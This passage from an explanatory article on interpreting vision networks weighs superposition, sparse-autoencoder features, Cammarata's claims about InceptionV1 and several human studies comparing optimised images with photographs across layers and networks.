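The activation of a single unit $u$ is then $\sum_k f_k\,d_{k,u}$, a mixture of every feature whose direction has a component along that unit. Suppose the component is 0.6 for cat faces and 0.5 for car fronts. A photograph with a cat face of strength 8 gives 4.8, and one with a car front of strength 10 gives 5.0, so both will appear among the top photographs. Strengthening the cat face raises the activation more than strengthening the car front by the same amount, so an optimiser without a diversity term may well produce only cat faces.

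### Pictures of directions

If superposition is the problem, the natural remedy is to visualise the directions $d_k$ instead of the units. In 2017 nobody knew how to find meaningful directions, and sparse autoencoders now offer a way. The ones that Colin and colleagues trained for most of their vision transformers turn each patch's activations into 7,680 feature strengths, ten times as many as there are activations. They keep the 38 largest, set the others to zero, and try to rebuild the original activations from what remains:

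$$z=\mathrm{TopK}_{38}(W h+b),\qquad \min\;\Big\|\,h-c-\sum_k z_k\,d_k\Big\|^2 .$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions $d_k$ together. A researcher can then optimise an image for one $z_k$, or rank photographs by its value. The remedy therefore changes what is explained, and works with both optimised images and photographs.

The evidence that learned directions are easier to understand than units is mixed. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in experiments with people and found that studying only units can hide differences between convolutional networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others. But *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) found no systematic difference between a network's original units and the features from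 two kinds of sparse autoencoder, in an automated comparison it describes as exploratory.

Even with a better target, feature visualisation still needs a good optimiser. In the ratings from *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, EnergyDPS did much better than MACO on the same sparse-autoencoder features. If the only obstacle were units that respond to several unrelated things, the two methods should have scored about the same.

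### Cammarata's reversal

Nick Cammarata helped popularise the superposition account as a co-author of *Zoom In*. In October 2026, while at the AI company Goodfire, he rejected it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he labels a working hypothesis. He argues that architectural problems overloaded InceptionV1's late layers, and that weak tools made those layers look even less coherent than they were.

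According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, Cammarata also now thinks that unit 55 detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats raise its activation, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it. He concluded this by looking at both extremes of its activation and by making the optimiser follow the activations that real images produce. He thinks the optimiser added whiskers and fur to the older pictures because ImageNet contains many cats and dogs.

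The V-shape reading explains both the foxes and the cars. But an optimiser adds whiskers only if they raise the activation at least a little, so the unit may respond more strongly to V shapes that belong to animals. The reading is easy to test. If it is right, a plain drawn V should activate the unit, and a car seen from the front should activate it more than one seen from the side, where the round wheels are prominent. Olah and colleagues similarly tested their curve detectors with drawn curves.

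Cammarata also withdraws what had been the main evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog units. He and Olah had thought that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. He now reports that no later unit uses that combination, and that he has never seen another published circuit of this kind. According to Leiphone's article, he now thinks the supposed dog units detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, which would explain why cars activate them.

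Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a unit's range grows during training the way a branch grows side branches. Leiphone gives the example of a unit that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then extends to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Each extension is reasonable, although rapeseed flowers and broccoli have little in common. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the units that were hardest to interpret, he found that they spread to related things in this way.

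This may explain how a unit became mixed, but it doesn't make the unit any easier to depict. A unit that responds to rapeseed flowers and broccoli has no single appearance, even if it developed in an orderly way. To explain it, a researcher would need several pictures and some account of how they are related.

In a more direct test of superposition, Cammarata reduced mixed3b from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no bypass, so all the information had to pass through those ten units. If networks combine unrelated features when they have too few units, each of the ten should have responded to many unrelated features. Leiphone reports that all ten were interpretable but broader than before. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles.

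That result counts against the idea that a network with too few units for its features always mixes them arbitrarily. It is less informative about late layers, because superposition causes little interference only when the features rarely occur together. Curves and edges are in nearly every photograph, so they would interfere a lot if they shared units arbitrarily. Dog breeds and car models would be a better test because they rarely appear together.

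### Where the 99% comes from

Leiphone reports that researchers once considered only about 5% of the units in InceptionV1's last layer interpretable. Cammarata reports that after ordinary architectural improvements, with no change to the network's size or training data, 99–100% are "easily interpretable". He also trained versions that varied 300-fold in size and found them broadly interpretable at every size. The smaller versions had coarser units, such as a single car unit where a larger network has separate units for many kinds of car.

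The rise from 5% to 99% cannot be credited to architecture alone, because the way the images are optimised also changed. Leiphone links the result both to modern architectures, such as the convolutional network ConvNeXt, and to optimised images that follow the activation paths of real photographs. Cammarata has evidence that architecture matters, since the original design still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. But a modern design is not enough if the optimiser is poor. In Görgün and colleagues' tests, CLIP could seldom identify the class from the images that the standard method made for ConvNeXt.

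The criterion is less clear than the method. "Easily interpretable" appears to be the researchers' own judgement of the pictures, and Cammarata sets no threshold for it in the essay's opening summary. For his similar figures on language models, he warns that the exact share depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". The second choice is especially important here, because whether unit 55 counts as clean depends on whether one accepts "V shape" as one thing or sees cats and cars.

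A clear picture can also make people overconfident. Among the six networks that Colin and colleagues compared, people were most confident in describing features of DINOv2, but they agreed least about what they were and did worst at pointing to where the features fired. The retrained InceptionV1 needs a similar test, in which people who have seen its pictures predict how its units respond to new photographs.

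Goodfire has run such prediction tests on a language model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model short descriptions of units. The judge predicted whether a unit would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. The researchers also accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic. The test result makes Cammarata's general position more plausible, but it doesn't help to decide whether the pictures of InceptionV1 are accurate, because the language model's units have no optimised images.

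*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but thinks it changes the overall picture of interpretability very little. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

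### What each account predicts

The three diagnoses make different predictions about a unit whose optimised image is hard to read.

| Diagnosis | Optimised images | Natural exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Weak optimisation | Clutter at first, then one clear subject once the method improves | One clear subject |
| Superposition | One of several subjects, or a mixture, even with a good method | Unrelated groups with little to connect them |
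| Overloaded layers and recursive generalisation | Misleading detail with old methods, then a shared property or one branch of a family | Varied subjects with a shared property or a chain of cases between them |

Recursive generalisation and superposition are hard to distinguish using only the top nine photographs, because rapeseed flowers and broccoli look just as unrelated as two features that share a unit by accident. Photographs with intermediate activations should be more informative. If a unit developed through recursive generalisation, they should include the yellow balls and the dogs in flower fields that connect the extremes, whereas superposition gives no reason to expect such connections.

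If superposition is the cause, sparse-autoencoder directions should have more coherent exemplars and clearer optimised images than the units do. Cammarata expects no such gain, and Leiphone reports finding autoencoder features several times broader than the original units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compared the two and found no systematic difference, which is a problem for the superposition account but doesn't confirm that autoencoders make things worse.

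### Units that photographs do not explain

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel built their automated measure to replace the human participants in the forced-choice task. It uses DreamSim, a model tuned to people's judgements of how similar two images are. For a query photograph $q$, the measure calculates its average similarity to the strongly activating references $E^+$ and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones $E^-$:

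$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-).$$

The estimated chance of choosing correctly between a strongly activating query $q^+$ and a weakly activating one $q^-$ is

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability moves away from one half. A unit's score is the average over 20 pairs of queries.

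Across individual units, the measure's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers then used the measure to select the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and ResNet-50. Its average score for the easy units was 0.99 in both networks, while its average for the hard units was 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. When 236 people did the task, their scores were close to these predictions.

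This success raises a slight problem for the forced-choice task. The measure only compares how similar photographs look, without identifying what a unit detects. Since it reproduces human scores almost as well as the noise allows, people may be doing the task in much the same way.

The researchers applied the measure to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and the best units scored about equally well in every network. Most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. In the networks with the most varied scores, the units formed two groups. One group scored much like the units of other networks. The other group scored only slightly above 0.5, a level at which the photographs gave almost no help.

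These near-chance units are evidence that weak optimisation is not the only problem, because the references were photographs, made without an optimiser. But they do not establish superposition. DreamSim compares whole images, so it may rate a flame and a fox's face as dissimilar even if they share the V shape that a unit detects. People might also miss the shape, although the task showed them both extremes.

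GoogLeNet had the highest average of all 835 networks, which is surprising given the reputation of its last layer. If about 95% of the 1,024 channels in mixed5b were unreadable in photographs too, they would make up about a seventh of the network's units, and its 42 hardest units would probably score close to 0.5 instead of 0.63. Photographs are probably enough to predict the extreme responses of many units whose optimised images look like nonsense. This would fit Cammarata's complaint about the tools, unless the researchers left out mixed5b when they excluded each network's first and last layers.

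Wider layers also tended to score better, at least among convolutional and linear layers. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel had expected this because of superposition, since fewer features have to share a unit when a layer has more units. Cammarata's account also predicts it, because units in a wider layer can specialise, and the top photographs of a specialised unit look more alike.

### Differences between networks

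The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues suggests that features from sparse autoencoders are clearer in some networks than in others. If mixed units were the whole problem, these features should be about equally clear in every network. The study compared two vision transformers trained on labelled images with four foundation models, which are networks trained on broad data for use in many tasks. Two of the foundation models, DINOv2 and DINOv3, learned from images alone, and the other two, CLIP and SigLIP, learned from images paired with text.

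To choose comparable features, the researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and found the three features in each network that contributed most to classifying it. This gave between 500 and 1,300 different features per network. They analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. The table gives the median scores in the pointing and describing tasks and, in the last column, the average confidence.

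| Network | Pointing (out of 100) | Plausibility of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

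ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size as the four foundation models, beat them all on pointing, plausibility and agreement. The autoencoders should have removed most of the effect of mixed units, so the gap probably reflects what the networks learned. Selecting features by their importance for ImageNet classes may have favoured networks trained to predict labels. The scores also reflect the combined effect of photographs, heatmaps and optimised images (made with MACO).

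Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's interpretability and how well it performs its tasks, and they conclude that the two are unrelated. However, they tested six networks, which are too few to rule out a relationship. The correlations ranged from −0.48 to −0.60 for ImageNet accuracy and from −0.54 to −0.77 for dividing a picture into labelled regions. Across 835 networks, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found a correlation of about −0.5 between ImageNet accuracy and their interpretability score. Both studies are consistent with a moderate trade-off, which is harder to reconcile with Cammarata's view, as Leiphone reports it, that better networks are easier to interpret.

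What did predict interpretability was locality, meaning how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, the researchers measured it as

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-\|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt n-1},$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. The result is 0 for a uniform heatmap and 1 if all the activation is at one pixel. Across the six networks, locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A feature that fires on one small part of a picture gives people something definite to look at, whereas one that fires across half the scene leaves them guessing.

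Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 study of nine networks, however, found no meaningful relationship between whether a unit had a clear local peak of activation and how easy it was to interpret. They compared individual units using the forced-choice task, while the 2026 study compared averages for whole networks using features from sparse autoencoders, so both results could be right. Locality might matter only after an autoencoder has separated the features, or it might be correlated with some other difference between the six networks. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on pointing, but the two networks also differ in other ways. Training the same network with and without the part of the objective that encourages local features would show whether locality itself makes features easier to understand.

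## Do optimised images get harder to read with depth?

A common view is that optimised images are clear in a network's early layers and become jumbled at greater depth. "Depth" can mean either how far into a network a unit lies (its layer position) or how many layers the whole network has. If layer position matters, pictures of units in mixed5b, the last module of InceptionV1, should be harder to read than pictures of units in mixed3a, the first. If the number of layers matters, pictures from a 201-layer network should be harder to read than pictures from the 22-layer InceptionV1, even for units at the same relative position.

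Either claim could be true without the other. The claim about whole networks also tends to be confused with one about newer networks, but deeper networks aren't always newer. DenseNet-201 has 201 layers and is older than the vision transformer ViT-B, which has only 12 blocks.

### Why early units are easy

A simple example with two imaginary units gives a reason to expect layer position to matter. Suppose an image consists of two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the optimiser may choose any image whose length $\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$ is at most 1.

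A unit in the first layer is essentially a linear filter. Take the filter $w=(3,-4)$:

$$a(x)=3x_1-4x_2 .$$

The best image is the filter shrunk to the permitted length, $(0.6,-0.8)$, and its activation is $3\times0.6+4\times0.8=5$. The gradient is $(3,-4)$ everywhere, so the optimiser reaches the same image wherever it starts. We can also use this image and its activation to calculate the unit's response to any other image. For example, the dot product of $(1,0)$ and the best image is 0.6, so the activation for $(1,0)$ is $5\times0.6=3$.

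Now take a later unit that adds the outputs of two detectors:

$$a(x)=\max(x_1,0)+\max(x_2,0).$$

Suppose that $x_1$ measures stripes, $x_2$ measures spots, and real images contain one or the other. The real inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each give an activation of 1, but the permitted input with the highest activation is $(0.71,0.71)$, which gives 1.41. This input is a blend of stripes and spots that may never occur in nature, and a person who sees it may wrongly conclude that the unit needs both patterns at once.

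The problem gets worse as a unit responds to more alternatives. With $n$ such detectors, the best image contains each pattern at a strength of $1/\sqrt n$ and produces an activation of $\sqrt n$. For 100 detectors, the activation is ten times that of any real image, but each pattern has only a tenth of its normal strength. Later units have more layers below them in which alternatives can accumulate, so their optimised images could well be harder to read.

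This argument doesn't show that optimised images must get harder to read with depth. If the unit took the larger of the two outputs instead of their sum, the best image would be pure stripes or pure spots, which is clear but shows only one of the patterns the unit responds to. A real picture also has room for stripes in one corner and spots in another, whereas the two-value image has to superimpose them. Nor does the argument imply that pictures should suddenly fail at a particular layer.

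### Straight and crooked paths

The gradient of the linear filter always points in the same direction. The gradient of the summing unit is $(1,0)$ while only the stripe detector is active and $(1,1)$ once both detectors are, so it turns by 45 degrees. If simple units are easier to explain, people should do better on units whose gradient turns less during optimisation.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used 84 units from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which had measured how well people did in the forced-choice task with optimised images. For each unit, they took the 20 photographs that activated it most, ran 512 steps of activation maximisation from each one, and measured the angle between each gradient and the next. If $g_{i,j}$ is the gradient at step $j$ of the path from photograph $i$, the average angle over the first $n$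 steps is

$$\bar a_n=\frac{1}{20\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\angle\big(g_{i,j},\,g_{i,j+1}\big).$$

Over the first few steps, this average had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the human scores (p = 0.001), so units with straighter paths tended to be easier for people. The correlation weakened as the researchers included more steps, and it was not significant over the full path. They also measured how far each path strayed from a straight line between the photograph and the finished picture, but this did not correlate significantly with the human scores (correlation 0.02, p = 0.86). The researchers describe the result as "very preliminary evidence".

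A correlation of −0.36 accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the units' ranks. The researchers also calculated the correlation for many path lengths before singling out the beginning, so the p-value is somewhat too low. Still, a link would make most sense at the beginning. The path starts at a photograph, so its first gradients describe how the unit behaves near natural images, which is what participants had to predict. The analysis did not examine whether paths become more crooked in later layers, so it supports only half of the argument from the worked example.

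### Layer by layer in InceptionV1

The appendix to Borowski and colleagues' paper reports no clear trend in performance with layer position, although the team had expected units in the lower modules to be easier for people who saw optimised images. Their first experiment tested five units in each of the nine Inception modules, and performance was fairly high in most of them. Only the first and last modules, mixed3a and mixed5b, seemed slightly harder than the rest, with photographs as well as with optimised images. The second experiment tested 16 units in each of five modules and gave similar results.

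These results show no sharp break with depth, but a moderate drop at a single module could easily go unnoticed in the first experiment. Each module had only 50 answers for each kind of reference image, so if 80% of the answers are right, two standard errors is about 11 percentage points. The second experiment collected several times as many answers per module, but split them among four ways of presenting the images.

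Both experiments also began at mixed3a, which follows three ordinary convolutional layers, so they cannot show whether optimised images become harder to use immediately after the first layer. They do count against the idea that the images are useful in the lower modules of InceptionV1 but not in the higher ones.

This finding is compatible with the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which describes the optimised images of mixed5b as mostly nonsensical, because the forced-choice task tests people's predictions, not whether they can say what a picture shows. Participants told Borowski and colleagues that they had relied on colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small local structures, among other clues. A collage that makes no sense as a whole can still contain colours and textures that help people choose between two photographs.

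Optimised images may well become harder to describe in the last module of InceptionV1, but the evidence for this is the judgement of the researchers who made them. To test this, people would have to describe optimised images from every layer without seeing any photographs.

### Photographs, layer by layer

Zimmermann and colleagues analysed layer position in all nine networks of their 2023 study, but only for natural exemplars. They averaged the scores of the tested units in each layer and calculated the rank correlation between these averages and the layers' relative positions. Most networks had no substantial correlation.

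The two exceptions were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained with CLIP's method. In both, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than early ones. The correlations were much smaller for the same architectures trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret at the expense of early ones. But CLIP training also replaces class labels with captions, so dataset size may not be the reason.

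This analysis does not show a sharp break after the first layers either, though it is poorly suited to finding one. A rank correlation detects a steady rise or fall, but a single step after the first of many layers would hardly affect it. The study also left out the very first convolutions.

One earlier experiment, in *Network Dissection* (2017), did include the first layer. Bau, Zhou and colleagues studied AlexNet, an eight-layer network that they had trained to recognise scenes. For each unit in its five convolutional layers, raters saw 15 photographs with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and decided whether a phrase written earlier by a person described most of those patches. The researchers counted a unit as interpretable if the raters accepted the phrase, and had the phrases evaluated a second time to check how consistent people were.

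| Layer | Interpretable units | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% |

The last convolutional layer was the easiest to describe from photographs. Bau and colleagues suggest that people are better at recognising and agreeing on objects and their parts than the shapes and textures of lower layers.

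The figure for the first layer is surprisingly low, since first-layer units are the only ones whose weights anyone can display directly as a colour picture. The likely reason is that an edge at a particular angle is easy to draw but hard to recognise and name from small patches of 15 photographs. Synthetic pictures may therefore be clearest in the first layers and photographs clearest in the last. If so, the advantage of photographs should grow with depth. Borowski and colleagues' results don't show a clear pattern of growth, but they don't cover the first layers, where synthetic pictures should do best.

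### Nine networks compared

The 2023 study is the main evidence on whether optimised images are less useful in deeper or newer networks. Zimmermann and colleagues had hoped that larger networks would be easier to understand, since features have less need to share a unit when there are more units. They chose nine networks that differ in four respects.

| What varies | Networks |
|---|---|
| Depth and width | GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
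| Type of building block | ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B |
| Training data (about 1 million or 400 million images) | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each with and without CLIP training |
| Resistance to adversarial examples | ResNet-50, ordinary and robust |

The smallest network, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million parameters, and ConvNeXt-B has 89 million. For the main comparison, the researchers drew 84 units at random from each network. They picked a layer first and then a unit within it, because the later layers of convolutional networks have more units and would otherwise have made up most of the sample.

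Crowd workers did the forced-choice task with nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating reference images. The query photographs came from the ImageNet training images that activated the unit most and least strongly. For each combination of network and type of reference image, at least 63 people passed the quality checks. Each completed 40 real trials, so about 30 people judged every unit. In total, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those passed all the checks.

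Photographs were more helpful than optimised images in all seven networks where Zimmermann and colleagues compared the two. They left two vision transformers out of the comparison because they had no satisfactory way to make optimised images for them. The standard method did not produce coherent pictures. A method designed for transformers did, but only with a step that adds large-scale noise to the image. The researchers thought this amounted to a random search for activating images, so they did not use it. The study therefore did not measure how useful optimised images are in transformers.

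With photographs, all nine networks scored about 80%, and most of the differences between them were not significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of about ten points, which they considered the smallest that would matter in practice. They found none that large, but smaller ones may exist.

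Scores with optimised images tended to be lower in networks that classify ImageNet more accurately, but scores with photographs showed no such relationship. This is the best evidence from experiments with people that optimised images have become less useful as networks have improved, though the researchers write only that there "might even be a regression".

The caution is sensible, because seven networks are few and two of them had other advantages. Researchers developed the method for GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and the robust ResNet-50 had special training that makes optimised images clearer. Both are also less accurate than the best networks in the 2023 study, which reach about 85%. Geirhos and colleagues report accuracies of 69% for InceptionV1 and 64% for a robust ResNet-50. Much of the apparent decline could come from these two networks, and it would then be weak evidence about the effect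 of accuracy itself.

Participants' confidence also suggests that the optimised images were hard to read. With photographs, people who felt sure of an answer were more likely to be right in almost all of the networks, but with optimised images this was true in two at most. In the others, people apparently could not tell whether they had understood an optimised image.

### Settings made for InceptionV1

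An obvious objection is that the study compared InceptionV1 at its best with other networks at their worst. Zimmermann and colleagues took this seriously. They found that the best settings could differ even between two units in the same layer, so they replaced two fixed settings with automatic rules, which they applied to each unit separately:

1. Run at least 2,500 steps of gradient ascent, and stop when the average size of the gradient is no longer falling.
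2. Make a set of images without the diversity term, and check that they activate the unit more strongly than any photograph in the dataset.
3. Add the diversity term with a weight of 1, and keep multiplying the weight by ten until the images no longer activate the unit as strongly as the best photograph.
4. Search between the last weight that worked and the first that failed, halving the interval six times, and keep the largest weight that works.

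The rules ensure that every optimised image in the 2023 study activated its unit at least as strongly as the best photograph. Görgün and colleagues later found that standard optimised images for ResNet-50 usually activated units less than the top photographs did, but weak activation of this kind cannot explain the 2023 study's low scores.

The rules do not fully resolve the objection, though. They select the most varied images that still activate the unit strongly, and those are not necessarily the clearest. The diversity term sometimes adds unrelated content, so setting it as high as possible may have made some images harder to read. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not revisit every choice in the method, including the random shifts and rotations and the coordinates in which the optimiser works. If excess fine detail is the main problem in modern networks, as Fel and colleagues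 believe, neither more steps nor a different diversity weight would remove it.

The study therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that the 2017 method, with some adjustment, is less helpful in several later networks than in the one researchers designed it for. That could be because the later networks' units are harder to depict or the method does not suit those networks.

### The gain from robust training

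Comparing the two versions of ResNet-50 comes closest to separating these possibilities. They have the same architecture and number of layers, but one had adversarial training, in which the network learns to classify adversarial examples correctly. The same procedure produced the optimised images for both.

People did substantially better with optimised images of the robust network, which scored significantly higher than every other network except GoogLeNet. The robust network has the same number of layers as the ordinary ResNet-50, so depth alone cannot explain why the ordinary one did so poorly.

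The usual explanation is that adversarial training removes many of the directions in which tiny pixel changes raise an activation, so the optimiser has to make visible changes. Consistent with this, Geirhos and colleagues found that optimised images and photographs produced more similar activations in a robust ResNet-50 than in an ordinary one. For some units, the best photographs even produced slightly higher activations than the optimised images. The optimiser seems less able to raise activations in the robust network by moving away from natural images.

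Adversarial training changes what the units respond to as well as how easy they are to optimise, so the gain does not show that the ordinary network's pictures were wrong. If units in the ordinary ResNet-50 use fine patterns that people cannot recognise, their pictures may be unclear because they show those patterns accurately. Even for the robust network, photographs remained far more helpful than optimised images.

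### Deeper or merely newer?

Several other comparisons suggest that the number of layers is a poor guide to how clear a network's optimised images are. Görgün and colleagues write that existing methods deteriorate on larger models, but their own results do not follow depth. Two of the vision transformers they tested, ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32, have the same number of blocks and differ mainly in the size of the patches they divide an image into. CLIP recognised the class about six times as often in the images the standard method made for ViT-L/32 as in those it made for ViT-L/16. The ViT-L/32 images also did better than those for ResNet-50. InceptionV1, the network most associated with the standard method, was not among the five tested, so the results cannot show how much worse the method does on other networks.

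Studies that used photographs disagree about which networks are harder to interpret. Borowski and colleagues note that *Network Dissection* found deeper networks more interpretable. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computed how clear, similar and mixed a unit's example images look, after checking these measures against people's judgements. Vision transformers usually scored lower than convolutional networks, which fits the idea that newer networks are harder to interpret. Among convolutional networks, however, the smaller and less accurate ones tended to score lower. By contrast, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that more accurate networks tended to score lower across the 835 they measured.

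These studies used different measures and samples of units, and natural exemplars may not follow the same trend as optimised images. But if greater depth itself made units incomprehensible, the studies should still all find that deeper units are harder to understand.

The training signal may matter more than depth. In Colin and colleagues' 2026 study, the four foundation models had less clear features than a network of the same size trained on class labels. The study covered only each network's final representation, so it did not test the effect of layer position.

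Colin and colleagues also compared each network's similarity judgements with people's. Some of these judgements were about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. The more closely a network matched people on one large set of these broad judgements, the more interpretable its features were, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for the pointing task. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as how similar two species of butterfly are, did not predict interpretability. Neither did the overlap between the parts of an image that the network and people attended to.

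One possible explanation is that a network trained on class labels groups images in ways people already have words for, while a network trained for many purposes can group them differently. Colin and colleagues go further and suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features that are useful but hard for people to grasp. The correlation is only suggestive because it comes from six networks, and it is not based on optimised images alone.

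### Slightly less extreme photographs

The forced-choice scores so far come from the easy version of the task, where the query photographs come from the two extremes of the unit's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two networks, ResNet-50 and its CLIP-trained version, with the same reference images but less extreme queries. The strongly activating query came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations in the medium version, and from the 95th and 85th percentiles in the harder versions.

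Scores fell close to chance in the medium version when the references were optimised images. The researchers did not test optimised images in the harder versions. Scores with photographs also dropped sharply in the medium version and fell further as the queries became less extreme.

The 99th percentile is still a strong response. About 12,800 of the roughly 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set activate a unit more than a query at that level. So optimised images helped people recognise only the most extreme cases, and barely helped with photographs that were merely in the top few per cent. Because of an oversight, the samples of 80 units differed across the difficulty levels, but the decline was much the same for the 63 units that all versions shared.

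We do not know whether optimised images of InceptionV1 would hold up better in the harder versions of the task, which did not include it or the robust ResNet-50. Optimised images had helped most with these two networks in the original task. But units that were easy in that task did not always stay easy, so a network's lead there might not carry over.

The researchers checked whether the harder task was fair. It might not be if a unit had one group of photographs with very high activations and a separate group with lower ones, because the reference images could then come from one group and the queries from the other. They plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen units in GoogLeNet and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate groups.

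That check offers limited reassurance, because it used a different network from the experiment and because a smooth distribution of activations can still contain different kinds of photograph at different levels. For example, a unit that responds to wheels and, 70% as strongly, to clock faces could easily have a smooth distribution. Its reference images would show only wheels, while a query from the 99th percentile might show a clock. Participants would then have to guess, even if every reference image were clear.

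## Do optimised images show what causes a response?

A person can do well in the forced-choice task by matching similar scenes, without knowing which part of a photograph a unit responds to. The task is therefore a poor test of the main claim for optimised images, which is that they separate what causes a unit's response from what only correlates with it. The Brendel Group designed another experiment to test that claim directly.

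### Predicting the effect of an intervention

If a wheel causes a unit's response and the road beneath it does not, hiding the wheel should lower the unit's activation, and hiding the road should leave it about the same. So if optimised images convey causes better than photographs do, people shown optimised images should be better than people shown photographs at predicting how hiding part of a picture changes the activation.

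In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a test in which a person sees a model's input, its output and an explanation, and says what would have to change to produce a different output. The Brendel Group simplified this to a choice between two changes.

Each trial starts with a photograph $x$ that strongly activates a unit. Let $x_m$ be a copy of it with a square covering the area at position $m$. The computer finds the positions that leave the activation highest and lowest:

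$$m^+=\arg\max_m a_u(x_m),\qquad m^-=\arg\min_m a_u(x_m).$$

The participant sees both copies and tries to pick the one that activates the unit more. For a wheel detector, the square would cover the wheel in one copy and perhaps a patch of sky in the other. Both copies show the same scene, so the participant can no longer choose between them by matching scenes.

The experiment used 18 units from InceptionV1, one drawn at random from each of two branches in each of the nine Inception modules. The square was 90 pixels wide, covered about 16% of the picture and was filled with the average colour of the pixels beneath it. Covered photographs are slightly unnatural, so the Brendel Group checked whether the squares disrupted the network as a whole. The network's five most probable labels before and after covering overlapped for 97.8% of the images. The check is lenient, but this result makes a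 large disruption unlikely.

Of the 323 crowd workers who took part, the results cover the 250 who passed all the quality checks, 50 for each of five conditions. Each of these workers saw one kind of reference image and judged every unit once. Two of the researchers also answered all the trials in all the conditions, to show how well people could do if they fully understood the task.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Two experts |
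|---|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Nine photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Five photographs and four optimised images | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for one patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

The margins are two standard errors. The paper's abstract gives 68% instead of 67% for optimised images.

### A small benefit from any kind of picture

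Crowd workers did slightly better with reference images (0.67 accuracy) than without them (0.60), and the kind of image made no significant difference. If participants were always right when they recognised the feature, and otherwise did as well as people without references, they would have recognised it in $(0.67-0.60)/(1-0.60)$ of trials, or about one in six.

The margins allow a difference of about five points in either direction between optimised images and photographs, so a small causal advantage for optimised images is possible, but a large one is not. The experts did slightly better with photographs, but their scores are harder to interpret because there were only two experts and they saw the same query images in every condition.

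In Borowski and colleagues' task, participants were more accurate with photographs (92%) than with optimised images (82%). Crowd workers showed the same advantage in that task, so the change of participants does not explain why it disappeared here. A more likely reason is that some of the advantage came from matching scenes.

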